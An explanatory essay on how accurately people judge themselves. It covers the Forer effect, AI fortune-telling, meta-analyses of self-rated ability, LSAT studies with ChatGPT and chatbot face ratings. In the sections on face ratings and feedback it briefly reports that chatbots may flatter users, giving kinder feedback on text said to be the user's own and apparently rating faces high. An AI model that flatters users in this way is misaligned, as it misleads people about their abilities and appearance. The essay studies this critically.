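*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes how Bertram Forer tricked his introductory psychology class. The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about things like hobbies and secret hopes, and a week later each received the same typed personality sketch with their own name on it. Forer had taken most of its 13 statements from an astrology book sold at newsstands.

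The students gave the sketch an average of 4.26 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics, and only five of them rated it below 4. They marked about ten of the 13 statements as true.

Most of those marks were probably correct. All but one of the students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, as most people do. Forer's point was that a statement that fits everyone can't describe anyone in particular, just as having two eyes doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. The students' mistake was to conclude from the sketch's apparent accuracy that the questionnaire worked. Thirty-eight of them rated it 4 or 5, including one who had accepted only five of the statements.

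Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect or the Forer effect. It doesn't require much flattery, since Forer's sketch also called the students insecure, and 35 of them agreed. But in later studies covered in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), people rated profiles as more accurate when they were mostly favourable.

### Profiles written by AI

A chatbot can produce a personal-sounding profile in seconds. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines Chinese social media users who ask the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes. Many of those who gave a clear opinion called its readings highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. These posts are poor evidence of accuracy, because people are more likely to post about a reading that seems strikingly right than one that seems wrong, and sceptics seldom join these discussions.

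*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment in which 238 people read predictions about their own behaviour. They judged the positive predictions more valid and more personal than the negative ones, although both kinds were made up.

People can rate a real personality analysis lower than Forer's fake one. *Raising Awareness of Conveyed Personality In Social Media Traces* (2017) reports on software that estimated people's personalities from their posts. Users rated how well the result agreed with their view of themselves, and the average was 3 out of 5, a neutral score. One likely reason is that a specific claim, such as that someone is less conscientious than most people, can be wrong.

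Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) tested the accuracy of such estimates by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer personality traits from Facebook posts. The models' estimates correlated with the users' own questionnaire answers at 0.29 on average, which is better than guessing but much too weak to describe one person confidently. The questionnaire answers are also self-descriptions, so a model could score well by reproducing people's illusions about themselves. *Visual BFI* (2016), a personality test made of pictures, was even designed to match people's own perception of themselves, so it would not correct a mistaken self-image even if it worked as intended.

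A stricter method is to give each person two profiles, their own and a bogus one, and ask which is theirs. Vague statements fit both, so they don't help people choose. In one such experiment, people picked out their real personality-test profile more often than chance, but couldn't pick out their real astrological one. Judged only by people's accuracy ratings, both methods would have looked good. The same experiment would work for a chatbot's answer to "What am I like?" and would cost little.

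### How well people know their own abilities

Abilities are easier to check than character because self-ratings can be compared with test scores and grades. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses of such comparisons. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.29.

To make that figure more concrete, suppose that two people rate their own ability and one gives the higher rating. If ratings and performance both follow bell curves, the chance that this person really is the better of the two is:

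chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With no self-knowledge at all it would be 50%. At the average correlation of 0.29 it is 59%.

| Ability | Correlation | Chance that the higher self-rating belongs to the better person |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | 0.63 | 72% |
| Academic ability | 0.33 | 61% |
| Sport | 0.31 | 60% |
| Work skills | 0.26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | 0.22 | 57% |
| Memory | 0.15 | 55% |
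| Nonverbal skills, such as reading expressions | 0.09 | 53% |

Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains much of the variation. A language learner quickly finds out whether a waiter understood them, but someone who thinks they can spot a liar seldom learns whether they were right. The language figure came from a single meta-analysis and may be too high. A larger one, *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, found a correlation of 0.47 across 67 studies. The correlations are also weak partly because an unreliable test can't correlate strongly with anything. In the meta-analyses that corrected for this, the average was 0.35.

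Taking a test barely improves people's judgement of their own performance. The correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.27 when people rated themselves before the test and 0.29 when they did so afterwards. So someone who has just finished an online quiz is little better able to notice a wrong score than they were before taking it. Friends might do better, because other people's predictions are sometimes more accurate than a person's own, according to the review *Flawed Self-Assessment*.

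### Calibration, with numbers

A correlation between self-ratings and performance shows whether people who rate themselves highly also perform well, but not whether they overrate themselves. If everyone in a class overestimated their score by exactly four points, the correlation would still be 1.

Calibration is how closely a person's estimate of their own performance matches the measured performance. For a group, two averages are useful:

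bias = average of (estimate − actual score)

average miss = average of (estimate − actual score), ignoring plus and minus signs

In this invented example, four people guess their scores on a 20-question test.

| Person | Estimate | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 16 | 10 | +6 |
| Tom | 13 | 9 | +4 |
| Priya | 9 | 14 | −5 |
| Jack | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Average | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The group's bias is zero, but the average error is 5 points and nobody came within 3. Maya and Tom might apply for jobs they can't do, and Priya and Jack might pass up jobs they could do well.

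Now suppose a flattering app persuades all four to raise their estimates by 5 points. Priya and Jack become exactly right, Maya is 11 points too high and Tom is 9 too high. The bias rises from 0 to 5, but the average miss is still 5. Flattery has removed the modest people's errors and increased the overconfident people's errors by the same total, so a study that reported only one of these averages would miss part of the effect.

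Real groups show a similar spread. In a trial reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 learners predicted their scores on a six-question test. On average, they underestimated their scores by about two-thirds of a question. But the errors had a standard deviation of about 1.6 questions, so a sizeable minority probably overestimated their scores.

### Overestimation without praise

People can also misjudge their performance when an AI model helps them without commenting on their ability. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 Americans to solve 20 logic problems from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, beside each problem and had to consult it at least once before answering. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people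 who had no AI. But on average they thought they had got 16.5 right, although nobody in the study scored above 16.

In a second study, the researchers promised extra money for accurate estimates and added a group without AI.

| Group | Actual score | Estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
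| Second study, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The last row shows that people without AI overestimated their scores just as much, so AI help doesn't seem to have created the error. It raised scores and estimates by about the same amount. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of this research, concludes that the gap between the two widens with AI, which the second study doesn't support. The comparison between the two groups is imperfect, though, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only five of those with it, mostly for finishing too fast.

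The error may still have a different source, since participants in the first study seem to have overrated ChatGPT more than themselves. They guessed that it would have solved 17.7 of the problems alone, but it averaged 13.7 in 100 test runs. About 59% of them relied on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Participants estimated that they would solve 11.6 problems without AI, both before and after the task, so working with ChatGPT didn't raise their opinion of their unaided ability.

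GPT-4o is also an old model. A current one would probably solve nearly all of these problems, so people who copied its answers and guessed 17 would underestimate their scores, even though they would be no better at judging their own work.

People were also poor at telling which of their answers were right. When one correct and one incorrect answer are picked at random from the same person, participants with ChatGPT were more confident in the correct one 62% of the time, and those without it 61%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect judgment 100%.

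People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation, though Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, calls this "a very striking effect" in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The knowledge was also self-reported, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may well overrate their test scores too. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills didn't predict how well they did on a task with an AI model.

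AI help can mislead people about their abilities in other ways. Koch describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed high after the system was gone. Koch also discusses a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with almost a thousand students. Those who practised maths with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than other students during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without the tutor. Even if the tutor never paid a compliment, a student who treated the practice score as a measure of skill would have badly overestimated their ability.

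### Apps that rate faces

Several dozen apps and websites use AI to rate people's looks, and some have had more than 7 million downloads, according to *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested general chatbot models rather than these apps. The models rated photographs of 102 people from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"), and the researchers compared the results with ratings from 2,513 people.

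| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with the average human ranking | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 0.59 for a typical person | n/a |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.4 | about 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5 | about 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7 | about 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.2 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Three of the models ranked the faces more like the human average than a typical person did, so they are fairly good at predicting which of two strangers most people will find more attractive. A single score is less trustworthy. About two-thirds of the variation in Grok's one-off ratings was noise rather than real differences between faces. Someone who uploads the same selfie twice may get two different scores.

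Grandas and colleagues conclude that the models systematically overrate beauty. The models did give higher ratings than people, but the human ratings are an odd standard. If the 102 people in the photos look typical, their average on this scale should be about 4. Human raters put them one point below that, while GPT-5.3 put them only 0.4 above it. Their neutral expressions may have lowered their ratings, but it is at least as plausible that the human raters were harsh.

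The study may also understate how much chatbots flatter real users. The researchers told the models to reply only with a number and didn't tell them that the photo showed the user. Chatbots give kinder feedback on writing when users say the text is theirs, and the same could happen with faces.

The gap between human and AI ratings depended on who was in the photo. People rated men 0.65 points lower than women, while the models rated them only about 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. All four models also rated Black faces more favourably, relative to white ones, than people did. Gemini rated West Asian faces 0.7 points below white ones. The set had only about ten West Asian and 13 Black faces, so these racial differences may reflect the particular individuals.

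Another problem with specialised rating software is that it learns the taste of whoever rated its training faces. In the face collection *SCUT-FBP* (2015), the "true" attractiveness of each face is the average of about 70 people's ratings. A larger successor, described in *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020), has 5,500 faces, all Asian or white, with scores from 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27. An app trained on that collection would give a 50-year-old Black woman a prediction of how a few dozen young adults would rate her, based on training data with no Black faces. People's tastes also differ a lot. Grandas and colleagues cite estimates that shared taste explains about 60% of the variation in attractiveness ratings and individual taste the other 40%.

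Much less is known about how a score affects the person who receives it. The downloads show that people are curious about their rating, but they don't show whether people believe it or feel worse afterwards.

### Harsh verdicts can be wrong too

A "brutally honest" rating, which a user might ask for after reading about flattering chatbots, is not necessarily more accurate. A tool that takes two points off every face's rating is as inaccurate as one that adds two. Many of the AI essay markers described earlier graded much more harshly than people did, but their harshness didn't make them accurate. A low score can feel more trustworthy than a high one because people assume that nobody would make up bad news.

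Companies can profit from inventing criticism. Umax, a popular face-rating app aimed at young men, shows a "potential" score beside the user's current one and sells subscriptions with advice on improving. A lower current score makes the possible improvement seem larger. The two scores insult and flatter the user at once, by implying that he is plain now but could be handsome. Like a flatterer's compliment, this criticism is not very informative, because the company has a reason to give it whether or not it is true.

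Grandas and colleagues disclose a related conflict of interest. They work for Qoves, which sells personalised beauty advice and could benefit if people decided that free chatbots were too kind to be useful. This is a reason to be careful with the word "overrate", but it doesn't make the results wrong. Others can check them, because the researchers planned the analysis in advance and used a public set of photos.

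### Which designs make self-assessment more accurate?

A popular idea is to have users predict their score before they see it. Koch recommends something similar for AI explanations, because predicting forces people to form an independent opinion first. Classroom evidence suggests that prediction isn't enough by itself. Tyler Miller and Lisa Geraci (2011) had college students predict their exam grades over a semester and offered extra credit for accuracy. The predictions didn't improve when students got minimal feedback. With more concrete feedback, weaker students predicted more accurately, but their grades didn't rise.

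*Designing Against Deskilling* reports a trial in which some learners received feedback about their own thinking while they worked with an AI assistant. These learners relied on the assistant less, but they predicted their scores no more accurately. They underestimated their scores by 0.60 questions, compared with 0.53 for learners who had the assistant without the feedback and 0.93 for those who had no AI. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.219). In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who were promised money for accurate estimates still greatly overestimated themselves.

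Comparing a score with other people's can make it more meaningful. *How Smart Do You Think You Are* (2012), a meta-analysis of self-estimated intelligence, describes such comparisons as the main source of people's opinions about their abilities. But the result depends heavily on the comparison group. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, someone who scored 14 with ChatGPT's help did better than about 45% of the other participants. The same score would be higher than nearly 90% of those in the earlier sample without AI, if those scores follow a bell curve. An app could truthfully report either figure, but the second is far more flattering.

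People may also fail to learn from comparing their work with that of others. In an experiment published in 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning had students grade other people's answers to a grammar test they had taken themselves. The best students then realised how well they had done compared with others, but the worst didn't lower their estimates of their own performance, probably because they couldn't recognise better answers. A tool that states the user's rank avoids that difficulty.

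Uncertainty is the easiest thing to add to a score. Test designers calculate it from the test's reliability, which is how closely two equivalent versions of the test would agree:

95% range = score ± 2 × standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If a quiz reports only a score of 112, the user can't tell how precise that score is. Intelligence tests usually have a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, if the quiz has a reliability of 0.8, a score of 112 means roughly 99 to 125, so the user may be slightly below average or well above it. With a reliability of 0.95, the range shrinks to between 105 and 119.

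Averaging repeated ratings from an unreliable tool also narrows the range. Grandas and colleagues calculated that they needed 41 ratings from Grok to get an average as dependable as one from six Claude ratings. But averaging removes only random variation, so if a tool consistently rates users too highly, the average will be too high as well.

Some evidence suggests that stating uncertainty changes people's judgement. Koch describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI model's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. Explanations that expressed the model's real uncertainty reduced the problem. Those experiments concerned trust in facts, so the result may not apply to ratings of the users themselves. A user who reads that their intelligence is "somewhere between 99 and 125" may remember only the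 125.

People also seem to rate themselves more accurately when the question is narrower. In the research that Zell and Krizan combined, self-ratings of specific skills correlated with performance at 0.28, and broad self-ratings at 0.18. *Self-perceptions of creativity do not always reflect actual creative performance* (2014) reports that people's ratings of their creativity on particular tasks were related to their performance on those tasks, but their overall confidence in their creativity was not. In the large meta-analysis of language skills, accuracy also varied with the criteria people used and whether they had received training. A learner can check "I can follow the news on the radio" by listening to a broadcast, but can't check "I'm good at languages" as directly.
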